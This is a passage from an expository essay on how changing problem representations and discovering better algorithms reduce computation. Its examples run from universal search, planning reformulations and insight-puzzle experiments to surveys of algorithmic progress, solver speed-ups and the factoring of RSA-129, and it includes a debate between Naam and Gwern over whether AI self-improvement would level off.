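These results concern the worst case. A class of problems counts as hard if some of its members are hard, even if people rarely encounter them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives several examples, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, but programs have found the best route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

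Translated planning problems can be just as manageable. In 2012, Rintanen described a satellite planning problem whose formula had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. His planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The plan covered only 20 time steps, so the formula avoided the exponential growth in Bäckström and Jonsson's argument.

A reformulation can be valuable if it works on the cases that arise in practice. Solvers can also accept an approximate answer or use a specialised method. For example, sorting n arbitrary items by comparing them takes about n log n steps, but sorting n numbers of limited length can take a number of steps proportional to n. Sometimes people can change the task itself. Gwern mentions warehouses with lines or barcodes on the floor, which let robots find their way without seeing as well as a person.

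But success on some cases is weak evidence about others. Designers of encryption deliberately choose problems with no known way for attackers to exploit their structure. Solvers that handle enormous planning formulas can fail on much smaller formulas that encode such problems.

### Searching through every possible method

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a procedure that finds a fast algorithm for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains, a program ℓ bits long gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, so shorter programs get a larger share.

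Let A be the best program for a problem, with length ℓ(A), and let T_A(x) be the time it takes to solve case x. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound on the time universal search takes as

T(x) ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) × T_A(x).

The first factor depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the case. Universal search therefore has the same growth rate as the best algorithm, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. But the first factor is so large that universal search is useless in practice. A program of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, gives a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰.

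Marcus Hutter later devised an algorithm that reduces this factor to 5. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), it works for problems with provably correct solutions and provable limits on running time. But it must search for the proofs, and *The New AI* notes that this search adds a fixed delay for each class of problem, which may also be huge.

Prior learning shrinks the first factor. Ray Solomonoff observed that a solver can describe a new program more briefly by reusing parts of earlier ones. Each bit supplied by a library of known methods halves the factor, so a library that supplies 70 of the 100 bits reduces it from about 10³⁰ to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

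Achille and Soatto derive a limit on how much learning can help. For an ideal solver,

log(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution h shares with the training data D. It is roughly the number of bits that somebody who has the data can leave out when describing the solution. Forty shared bits allow a speed-up of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, while data that share nothing with the solution give none. The complexity of the process that generates the data also caps the speed-up, because a simple source contains only a few bits to learn.

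They also consider how the benefit grows with more data, under the conjecture that shared information follows a power law. For a solution of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a power-law exponent of 0.5, their formula gives a logarithmic speed-up of 95 after training on a million tokens and 99.5 after 100 million, with a ceiling of 100. The benefit of more data levels off for a solution of a given length, though longer solutions have higher ceilings.

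These results apply to tasks with a reliable way to check answers, and the formulas describe the best possible solver, not any existing AI system. The formulas show that to estimate how much compute a discovery will take, a forecaster would need to know how many bits of the missing method existing knowledge fails to supply, but nobody can count those bits before finding the method.

### When looking for a new representation pays

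Aenugu's 2026 preprint treats the search for a representation as a decision about how to spend computation. A solver can continue with its existing methods or spend some effort on finding a new one. Aenugu proposes that looking for a new representation is worthwhile when

expected discovery cost + expected cost with the new representation < expected cost of continuing with the old one.

The solver doesn't know these compute requirements in advance, so it has to judge from its progress. Aenugu calls a sustained fall in progress per unit of computation a bottleneck, and suggests that people feel it as tedium or frustration. Aenugu's examples include John Napier, who complained of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions and developed logarithms to replace them with simpler operations.

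A discovery can also pay for itself later, if the same representation makes other problems cheaper. With discovery cost D, a cost of c per case under the old representation and c′ under the new one, n similar cases repay the discovery when

D + n × c′ < n × c.

Suppose finding a new representation takes 10²² operations and reduces the work per case from 10²⁰ operations to 10¹². For a single case, finding and using the new representation takes about 100 times as many operations as using the old one. The totals are equal at 10²² / (10²⁰ − 10¹²), or about 100 cases. The new representation reduces the total roughly tenfold over a thousand cases and about 10,000-fold over a million.

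The break-even point barely depends on how good the new representation is. Even if it reduced each case only to 10¹⁹ operations, solving about 111 cases would save as much computation as the discovery used. The chance of success matters far more. If an attempt takes 10²² operations and has a 10 percent chance of working, the solver needs about 1,000 cases to justify it.

If the new method runs in 10¹² operations, a budget of 10²² operations leaves universal search a factor of 10¹⁰ for trying candidate programs, which is enough to find about 33 unknown bits. A solver with more relevant knowledge could find a much longer program with the same budget, because fewer of the program's bits would be unknown.

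Aenugu's inequality is a conceptual proposal and, by design, does not specify how a solver comes up with candidate representations. It also compares only the resources each option requires, not whether those resources are available. If the old method takes 10³⁰ operations for one case and nobody can run that many, continuing with it isn't an option, and finding a new representation may be worthwhile even for that one case.

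### A proposed conservation law

*The Program Is Still There* (Silva, 2026) claims that knowledge about a problem can replace search at best one for one, so their total never falls below a fixed amount. The claim applies to algorithms that learn about a candidate program only from its score. Each candidate has several fields with d options each. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set.

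Simon's safe, with 10 dials of 100 settings each, fits this definition. If the lock is silent and every dial starts in the wrong position, nothing happens until all 10 are right, so the coupling width is 10. If the lock clicks for each correct dial, and the score is the number of clicks, a solver can improve the score by changing one dial, so the coupling width is 1.

Silva proves that when only one combination improves the score, a search guided only by scores may have to test (d − 1)^κ candidates. For the silent safe, that is 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. All the scores are the same until every coupled field has changed, so the solver may try the right combination last. The result doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis, but with a single answer it reduces to an older bound on finding a needle in a haystack, as Silva acknowledges in a revised version.

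The conservation law adds the cost of describing a reformulation. If K is the length of the shortest such description in bits, then, apart from a small correction,

K + log₂(remaining search) ≥ κ × log₂(d − 1).

For the safe, the right-hand side is about 66 bits. A note with the correct settings of three dials provides about 20 bits and leaves 99⁷ combinations for the other seven, or about 46 bits.

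The theorem applies only when there is exactly one answer, the score is all-or-nothing, and the reformulation preserves both the scores and the coupled structure. Most importantly, the answer must have no description much shorter than a full list of its settings. The combination 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 fails this condition because a few bits are enough to describe it. In a similar example from Silva, k yes-or-no fields score only if every one is "yes". Combining them into a single field takes about log k bits to describe, yet it reduces the coupling width from k to 1.

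Many of the largest known savings, such as the rule for placing queens, come from this kind of pattern, so the law doesn't exclude them. The law counts the length of a description but not the effort of finding it. It also doesn't apply to algorithms that examine how a candidate works, much as the bound on learners that see only averages doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination. Silva argues that such algorithms give up coverage, failing on some problems that a complete search would eventually solve.

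Silva also built a program that found compact rules for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences. The paper's original version, from June 2026, treated the rise in search time with rule length as a test of the theory. The revised version attributes the rise to the order in which the program tries its strategies. The recorded times run from 10 to 600 seconds, which is fewer than six doublings, so they can't show whether search time doubles with each extra bit.

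The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Silva used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop and check the proofs. The central theorem is plausible because it is close to the counting argument that a short description can't pick out one of 10¹⁹ combinations that have no pattern. The theorem excludes answers that do have patterns, which a general law about discovering programs would need to cover.

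### Does intelligence get steeply harder to design?

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, which Gwern quotes at length, the writer Ramez Naam uses complexity arguments to dispute the idea that an AI could rapidly design ever more intelligent successors. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but computational chemistry remains hard because the computation required rises so steeply with the size of the molecule. If designing intelligence is similar, each improvement will take far more work than the last.

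Naam illustrates this by supposing that the work needed to design an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, so doubling the intelligence takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the team's work. But twice the work produces a design only about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. In a follow-up, Naam presents a reader's spreadsheet in which progress levels off for almost every nonlinear relationship between intelligence and work. The spreadsheet includes the benefit of hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not of hardware that others develop over time.

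Gwern replies that an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. More importantly, Gwern argues, progress levels off in Naam's model because the model holds computing fixed. Under the same quadratic cost, an AI twice as intelligent as the team and with eight times as much computing could do 16 times the team's work. That is enough to design a successor four times as intelligent as the team, or twice as intelligent as the AI itself. Each improvement would take more work than the last, but improvements would stop only when the AI could not obtain more resources.

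Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. The ratings of the best chess program in 2016 and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak implied that the program would score about 94 percent in individual games and have about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Chess and Go are computationally hard in their general forms, but programs still overtook people.

Naam's quadratic scaling is an analogy, not a lower bound. Even if it described current design methods, a new representation could lower the exponent, and at an exponent of 1 the AI in his example could design its equal without extra computing. Gwern's objections undermine Naam's conclusion but don't show that rapid improvement is likely, since they don't measure the exponent either. Gwern concludes that a useful limit would need a much more detailed analysis, linking algorithms' performance to capability gains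 across many tasks and to the resources an AI could acquire. The analysis would also have to account for the computation that AI research experiments require.

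## Experiments that change the representation and keep the problem fixed

Researchers can measure how much a representation matters by giving a solver the same problem in two forms and comparing the work each takes. They have done this with puzzles, planning programs and people. The results show how much a given representation helps, but they are weaker evidence of how often a solver would find it alone, because the researcher has usually found it first.

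### Missionaries and cannibals

Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Wherever missionaries are outnumbered, the cannibals eat them. The task is to get everyone across safely in as few crossings as possible. *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (Amarel, 1968) reformulated this puzzle five times and also generalised it to N missionaries, N cannibals and a boat that holds k people.

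A plain formulation gives each person a name and records whether they are on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat. Each step loads one person, unloads one person or moves the boat. With six people and a boat for two, this formulation has 992 states.

Amarel then proved that the solver can ignore the rule about the boat. Both banks are safe only if the left bank has all the missionaries, none of them, or equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Any boatload that takes the group from one of these arrangements to another is also safe. Loading, crossing and unloading can therefore count as one step, and the solver only has to record which bank each person and the boat are on. This leaves 128 states.

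The names don't matter either, so a solver can record just the number of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank and the position of the boat. This gives 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 for the original puzzle, of which only 20 are safe. Counting saves states for the same reason as in Gripper, where the planner could count identical balls instead of naming them.

Amarel's next version restated the puzzle as a logical proof that the goal can be reached from the start. This change of notation left the search the same, but it made the following step easier to express.

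That step used a symmetry in time. Running a solution backwards and swapping the banks gives another valid solution, so a solver can search forward from the start until it meets the mirror image of its own search. This halves the search depth. The shortest solution to the original puzzle takes 11 crossings, but the solver has to explore only the first five, because the sixth connects them to their mirror image.

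For the last version, Amarel plotted the states on a grid, with missionaries on one axis and cannibals on the other. The safe points form a Z. A solution can move along the top bar, jump to the diagonal, then jump to the bottom bar and follow it to the end. Amarel turned these movements into macro-operators, which connect at most k + 5 important states no matter how many people have to cross.

The table compares these representations for the original puzzle and a larger one. The first two rows come from counting the possible arrangements, and the last two use Amarel's formulas.

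| What the solver records, besides the boat's position | 3 of each, boat for 2 | 9 of each, boat for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each named person's place, including the boat | 992 | about 179 million |
| Each named person's bank | 128 | 524,288 |
| The number of each group on the left bank | 32 | 200 |
| Important states connected by macro-operators | at most 7 | at most 9 |

Recording numbers instead of names changes the growth from exponential to quadratic in N, and the macros remove the dependence on N. The grid also shows when the puzzle has no solution. A boat for four or more can always get everyone across, but a smaller one must hold at least (N + 1)/2 people, so five missionaries and five cannibals can't cross in a boat for two.

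The macros work for related puzzles too. In one of Amarel's examples, nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank have to change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat for four. Three macros solve it in 15 trips.

These figures count states, and a smaller count saves little time if the original search was already easy. Amarel notes that a computer can solve the three-and-three puzzle by exhaustive search. People find it much harder, especially the sixth crossing, in which a missionary and a cannibal have to go back to the side they came from. According to Amarel, people solved the puzzle far more easily as a path across the grid, but he reports no measurements. He also leaves open whether the grid would help a machine look for patterns.

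The table also leaves out the work of finding the new representations. Amarel noticed the time symmetry by studying diagrams of searches that had already solved small cases. He thought that computers of the 1960s could prove such a symmetry, and that programs to look for one would soon be possible. But he wrote that very little was known about how a machine might choose the basic elements of a description, for example by using numbers of people instead of names, a change that produced one of the largest reductions in the table.

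### Planning programs

Planning researchers have since automated several kinds of reformulation. Their programs rewrite a planning problem in the same formal language, so researchers can run a planner on both versions and compare the results. Alarnaouti and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of such techniques published between 1980 and January 2022, most of them about macro-operators.

The review describes each technique's strengths and weaknesses but doesn't estimate an average speed-up, because the studies used different test problems, planners and hardware. It included only studies that proposed a technique and tested its usefulness. Researchers are more likely to publish techniques that worked, so the included studies probably make such techniques look more useful than they are.

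Even so, the review lists drawbacks for every technique. Macros raise the branching factor and can use more memory. Several systems try to limit these drawbacks. MUM accepts a macro only if the number of possible actions it adds is within an order of magnitude of the number the planner already has. ASAP chooses a planner and a set of macros together. MeVo keeps changing its macros as new problems arrive, because these may not resemble the problems it trained on.

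Another technique removes actions that a macro has made redundant. In Gripper, a macro can combine picking up a ball, moving to the other room and dropping it, so the planner can do without separate actions for picking up and dropping. With four balls and two grippers, the original planner needs 11 actions, because the robot can carry two balls at a time. The reformulation shortens the search to seven steps, but each macro carries only one ball, so the full plan contains 15 basic actions, four more than the original. If the goal is for the robot to end up holding a ball, the reformulated problem has no solution.

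Planners can also save work by ignoring actions that look useless. In Gripper, a robot normally needs to pick up balls only in the room where they start, so the planner can rule out picking them up anywhere else. The review calls these restrictions entanglements. They reduce the branching factor, but if the robot has to put a ball down partway and pick it up again, they could remove every solution. Finding entanglements exactly is as hard as solving the planning problem, so it could take as much work as it saves, and most methods only approximate them.

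Planners sometimes benefit from splitting actions instead of combining them. Many planners list every possible action before they start searching. An action that involves six objects, each chosen from 20, has 20⁶, or 64 million, possible versions. Splitting it into two actions with three objects each would leave only 16,000. But splitting makes plans longer and may raise the branching factor. The planner also has to prevent other actions from interfering between the two halves. The halves often need to share information, and in the review's Gripper example, splitting an action doesn't reduce the number of objects it involves.

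A planner's speed can change when the same actions and objects are listed in a different order. Reordering them leaves every state, action and solution unchanged, so a count like Amarel's would stay the same. A planner that sorts the list internally may barely be affected. The benefit of a representation therefore depends on the solver as well as the problem, and a speed-up with one planner is weak evidence that another will speed up too.

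### Puzzles with the same structure

Psychologists have run similar comparisons on people. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 27 positions.

Other puzzles have the same 27 positions and the same moves between them, but are described with a different story. In one, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other. In another, the monsters keep their globes but change their sizes. The monsters correspond to the pegs in the passing version and to the disks in the changing version. A computer searching the positions would do the same work in both, but people took about twice as long on average to solve the changing version.

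In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon extended these experiments to more versions. The hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Later research suggests that much of the difference comes from how much people have to hold in memory in each version. With physical disks, people can see the current position and which disks are free to move, but in some of the other versions they have to work this out.

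The gap between easy and hard versions was much smaller when participants manipulated the puzzles on a computer instead of thinking aloud with pencil and paper. And because these puzzles all have the same small number of positions, we can't tell from a 16-fold difference whether the gap would grow with larger puzzles or remain a constant factor.

### Matchstick arithmetic

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the researchers supplied the representation. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) studied puzzles in which people first have to abandon a misleading representation. They showed participants false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. For each equation, only one move of a single stick makes it true.

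Every solution is a single move, so the puzzles differ mainly in how hard it is to think of that move. Knoblich and colleagues predicted two sources of difficulty. People bring assumptions from ordinary arithmetic, such as the assumption that an equation has only one equals sign. They also see familiar symbols as wholes. People easily see VII as a V and two separate sticks, but few think of an X as two sticks that could form a V.

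In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle. They later solved a second set that required the same kinds of move. The table gives examples from the first set and the median times for both sets.

| What has to change | Puzzle | Solution | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 s | 33 s |
| A number and the plus sign | I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 s | 38 s |
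| The plus sign, into a second equals sign | III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| An X, into a V | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 s | 42 s |

The differences in the first set matched the predictions, and they mostly disappeared in the second set. For the puzzle with two equals signs, the median time fell at least thirtyfold. It might have fallen further without the time limit, because Knoblich and colleagues counted every failure as 300 seconds.

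They repeated the first part with 38 people in Munich and different equations. The medians were similar, at 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds in the order of the table. An experiment with 78 students in Chicago gave 61, 95, 300 and 300 seconds. The American students were slower at reading Roman numerals, which may have contributed to their difficulty with the X.

The Chicago experiment also tested whether people had simply memorised the earlier equations. One group saw the same equations again, while others saw new numerals, a new order or both. The share of puzzles solved rose in every group, from 64–71 percent to 95–99 percent. For the puzzle with two equals signs, people who saw the identical equation again took a median of 6 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for those who saw different numerals in a different order. Familiarity helped a little, but most of the gain came from knowing what kind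 of move was possible.

One result didn't fit the theory. Knoblich and colleagues expected the hard puzzles to become as easy as the simplest ones, but in Chicago the two hardest kinds became easier than the simplest ones. They acknowledge that their explanations for this are ad hoc. The times are also indirect evidence of what participants were thinking, though such a specific pattern would be hard to explain without some change in how participants saw the equations.

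The experimenters revealed the solution to anyone who ran out of time, so the improvement in the second set doesn't show that people found the new representation themselves. The first set is more informative about unaided discovery. In all three experiments, at least half of the participants failed to find the second equals sign within five minutes. In a further experiment, 61 percent of a group of 18 found it. But everyone knew that a solution existed and took one move. Researchers working on an open problem know neither, so these success rates can't be used to estimate how often they find new representations.

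### Patterns that appear only after recoding

A learning system may also find a pattern easy to detect in one encoding of the data and very hard to detect in another. Suppose a learner sees two whole numbers from 1 to 10 and has to predict an output, which is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Whatever value either number takes, the output is 1 in one case out of ten, so neither number is useful by itself. If the learner subtracts one number from the other, the pattern becomes obvious, because the output is 1 exactly when the difference is 0. This rule also works for numbers the learner has never seen, whereas memorising all 100 pairs would give no answer for 11 and 11.

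In 1997, the philosopher Andy Clark and the computer scientist Chris Thornton called problems "type-1" if a learner can find the relevant pattern by sampling the data as originally encoded, and "type-2" if it must recode the data first. The parity functions that learners restricted to averages can't learn are an extreme case of a hidden pattern. Clark and Thornton argued that brute-force search can't solve type-2 problems in general, because there are infinitely many ways to recode the data. Yet they thought that such problems are common, from controlling simple robots to learning a language, and that people and animals routinely solve them.

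Clark and Thornton proposed that learners manage this by reusing representations from simpler problems. For example, a child who can already recognise words doesn't have to look for grammar in raw sound. They suggested that language and culture extend this strategy, since people can learn a useful representation from someone else instead of searching for it. This resembles the earlier result that a library of known methods reduces the search needed to find a new program.

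One objection is that the distinction depends on what the learner can examine. A learner that automatically compares pairs of inputs would find the equality rule without recoding anything, so the same problem can be type-1 for one learner and type-2 for another. There are also infinitely many possible recodings, but a learner that tries simple ones first would reach subtraction quickly. It could still take impossibly long to find a complicated one. The distinction is useful for describing a particular learner and encoding, but it doesn't provide a lower bound on the computation a problem requires.

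### Abstractions in language models

Language models learn from text that records useful representations people developed over centuries. Aenugu argues that this lets the models combine existing mathematical ideas in new ways, but considers it an open question whether they can form new abstractions.

Aenugu suggests that human limitations may help people find useful abstractions. Suppose a person can compare only 10 concepts at a time. Arranging a million concepts into six levels of groups, with 10 choices at each level, reduces the search from a million comparisons to about 60. A small working memory gives people a strong reason to create such groups, and that reason is weaker for a computer that can consider everything at once. Aenugu proposes that giving AI systems similar constraints might help them discover useful abstractions too. The argument is theoretical, and tight limits might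 just make a system perform worse.

Aenugu describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues (2026) that tested whether GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would form the abstract concept of zero on its own from training on language. It didn't, but it learned the concept quickly from a few examples. The matchstick experiments showed a similar difference between discovering an idea and using it after seeing the answer.

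GPT-2 is far smaller than current models, so its failure with one concept is weak evidence about what they can do. Current models are harder to test because their training data probably contain any established abstraction an experimenter might choose. For a convincing test, experimenters would have to remove every trace of the concept from the data or use one that nobody had published. They would also need to record how many attempts the model made and how much computation those attempts took. The examples that taught GPT-2 about zero came from people who already had the concept. The model's quick learning therefore shows that adopting an abstraction can be easy, but gives no estimate of how difficult it would be to discover one.

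## The historical record of algorithmic improvement

The history of algorithms is more direct evidence about discovery because it shows when people found better methods and the long periods when they found none. It can give a rough idea of how often the computation needed to solve a problem falls sharply, and by how much.

### Problems in textbooks

Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) is the broadest survey. They used the coursework of 20 leading universities to choose 11 areas of computer science, then took one widely used textbook from each area for each decade since the 1960s. Some areas had no early textbooks, which left 57 books. They included a problem if a textbook author treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it. This gave 113 problems, each with a "family" of algorithms that solve it.

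Sherry and Thompson searched more than 1,137 papers for every algorithm that lowered its family's worst-case growth rate, for example from n² steps to n log n. They counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer on an ordinary computer and ignored gains from spreading the same work over more processors.

One of the families solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the consecutive run with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. Ulf Grenander's brute-force method of 1977 took about n³ steps. Within two years he had lowered this to n², and Shamos had lowered it to n log n. In 1982 Kadane found a method that reads the list once, keeping a running total and restarting it whenever it falls below zero. For a million numbers, Kadane's method takes about 10¹² times fewer steps than the brute-force one. Compute growing fourfold a year would take about 20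 years to provide the same gain. No method can improve on Kadane's growth rate, because any method has to read all n numbers.

Most algorithm families have improved less dramatically. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even for large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because somebody replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. Sherry and Thompson compared the yearly rates with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

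| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| One million | 30% | 15% a year |
| One billion | 43% | 28% a year |

Better algorithms save more computation on larger problems when they reduce how fast the required computation grows with problem size. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, the same series of discoveries cut the computation by a factor of 15 for a hundred items and about 4 million for a hundred million. For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed those from hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

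These figures ignore constant factors, which could make a method with a better growth rate slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson counted the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families and found nearly the same gains as when constant factors are ignored, though fast matrix multiplication is a known exception. Sherry and Thompson also counted a change from one exponential method to another as zero improvement, since neither can finish a problem of the sizes they considered.

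Many of the families that stopped improving had already reached the best possible growth rate. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of lower bounds which found that about half of the problems in a similar collection already have such algorithms. This finding gives limited support to forecasts based only on compute. The lower bound is often just the time it takes to read the input, and people rarely need more compute to solve problems that have such fast algorithms.

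The families that began with exponential methods, 31 percent of the sample, are a closer match for the hypothetical search of 10³⁰ operations. If all of the 14 percent with enormous gains came from this group, nearly half of it ended up with a fast method. In their check on step counts, Sherry and Thompson also report that 7 percent of families went from exponential to polynomial time, which would be just under a quarter of the group. If these problems had 45 years on average in which to improve (an assumption, though many of the families date from the 1970s), the chance of a transformative discovery was between about 0.6 and 1.3 percent a year for each problem.

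At 1 percent a year, a forecast that ignores such discoveries has a 10 percent chance of being overtaken within a decade and a 33 percent chance within 40 years. But the chance probably isn't constant, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force one that nobody has tried hard to beat. For arranging a search tree to make lookups as fast as possible, Donald Knuth replaced exponential time with n³ in 1971, and Hu and Tucker reached n log n the same year. A problem that has resisted several decades of serious work probably has a lower yearly chance of a breakthrough than a new one.

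### Solvers on real problems

Growth rates describe worst-case running time in theory, but some programs also have records of actual running times. Running old and new versions of these programs on the same computer shows how much of the speedup came from faster algorithms rather than faster machines.

The best-known record is for mixed-integer programming. A company might use it to choose how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials, when some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers first ignore the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier, and then deal with any fractions in the answer. They may split the problem into two cases, such as at most 2 trucks and at least 3, or add a constraint called a cutting plane, which excludes the fractional answer without excluding any whole-number answer.

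*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) reports that better software made mixed-integer optimization solvers about 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, while hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. The combined speed-up is around 450 billion times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar software trend, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, but a speed-up from Moore's law of only about 1,500 times. The two hardware figures probably refer to different kinds of machine, so whether algorithms and hardware appear to have contributed equally can depend on which computers are compared.

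The same paper points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells such a solver, designed the benchmark and did the analysis. He had a reason to show large gains. However, the test recorded any run longer than 30,000 seconds as 30,000, which understated the gains by making the older, slower versions look faster than they were.

Most of the progress came in small steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports further speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from algorithms and hardware together, and attributes them to decades of improvement in many components. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes the one large jump, a release that was almost ten times faster than the one before, after the developers added cutting planes and several supporting features. At the usual pace, a tenfold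 gain would have taken about three and a half years. The chart it reproduces labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", and some of the theory was old, since Ralph Gomory had proposed his cutting planes in the 1950s. A forecaster who had looked at unused ideas as well as existing software might have had some warning.

A theoretical breakthrough can also turn out to be useless in practice. For linear programming, the version of the problem without whole-number requirements, the standard simplex method is usually fast but can take exponential time in the worst case. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* notes that no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Other improvements did speed up linear programming in practice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a review of 1985 to 1995, which concluded that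 algorithms had mattered as much as hardware.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logical satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In the areas where a comparison was possible, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and progress looked fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs, for instance, gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware was responsible for perhaps half of that gain. But one new program accounted for nearly all of the progress in chess between 2007 and 2013.

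*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) describes an experiment that directly compared how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress in SAT solving. One team ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers, and the other ran new solvers on 20-year-old computers. Algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The older solvers date from around the time when conflict-driven clause learning became the dominant method. When a solver using this method reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids the combination, so it never explores the same dead end again.

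All of these comparisons treat hardware and algorithms as separate contributions. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that algorithmic progress may depend on hardware. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try most of them. If so, some of the gain credited to algorithms required faster machines, and a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

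### Which problems get into the record

Sherry and Thompson's sample comes from textbooks, so it probably contains too many problems that people have made progress on. A problem with a series of increasingly clever solutions makes a good chapter, while one that nobody has made progress on may get a paragraph or nothing. The yearly chance of about 1 percent may therefore be too high for an arbitrary unsolved problem. This bias would be hard to correct because nobody keeps a complete list of the problems that people tried and gave up on.

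In SAT solving, measured progress can depend heavily on which problems are chosen. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compiled solving times to illustrate how fast the field was moving. One of his problems took 311 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds with a 1996 one, a factor of about 15,000. Grace compared these figures with results from solver competitions, where the organisers chose the problems without knowing how much the next generation of solvers would improve on them. The average problem in the industrial and handcrafted categories took 35 percent less time after two years, though some problems took longer. Times improved faster on harder problems, by 24 percent a year where the original time was more than 100 seconds and by 9 percent a year where it was less than one second.

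The competitions covered a different period, 2007 to 2011, so part of the contrast may reflect a real slowdown after clause learning arrived. Still, Grace recommends trusting competitions over retrospective comparisons, and problems that someone singled out early over problems that became famous because performance on them improved. Even Marques-Silva's list includes a formula that no solver from 1994 to 2008 finished within the time limit.

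Other choices make the surveys understate progress. Sherry and Thompson left out methods that give approximate answers. Of the 118 problems Li and colleagues studied, about 20 percent had benefited from approximation. Between a quarter and a third of those with no known polynomial-time exact method had an approximate one. The gain for a given problem was usually either negligible or huge.

### RSA-129

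Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is much harder. RSA encryption, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, depends on this difference. Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public that August in his *Scientific American* column *A new kind of cipher*, describing it as a cipher that "would take millions of years to break".

The column actually gave a much larger number. *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article* (2025) recounts that Rivest expected factoring the product of two 63-digit primes to take about 40 quadrillion years. He and his colleagues also offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt a message protected by a slightly longer, 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129.

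A team won the prize in 1994. Atkins, Graff and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the estimate in their account of the work, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Rivest had assumed a computer that could do a billion modular multiplications a second (multiplying two numbers of this size and taking a remainder), which would do about 1.3 × 10³³ in 40 quadrillion years. Rivest no longer remembered where the figure came from. The most likely source is Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit prime that is at most 1.3 × 10³², a tenth of the figure implied by the estimate, so Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted the zeros.

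Pollard's method was probably the fastest with a published analysis of its running time, but a faster one was available. *Factoring method chronology* dates the continued-fraction method to 1975. That method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of digits. Pomerance's formula for it in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ steps for a 125-digit number, or about 200 million years at a billion steps a second. The formula is a heuristic and its steps are not quite the same as multiplications, but the published estimate may have been about 200 million times too high when it appeared.

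Whereas Pollard's method searches for a divisor, Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981, which broke RSA-129, searches for squares. Pomerance explains the idea with a school contest problem that allowed five minutes to factor 8051. Since 8051 is 90² − 7², it equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

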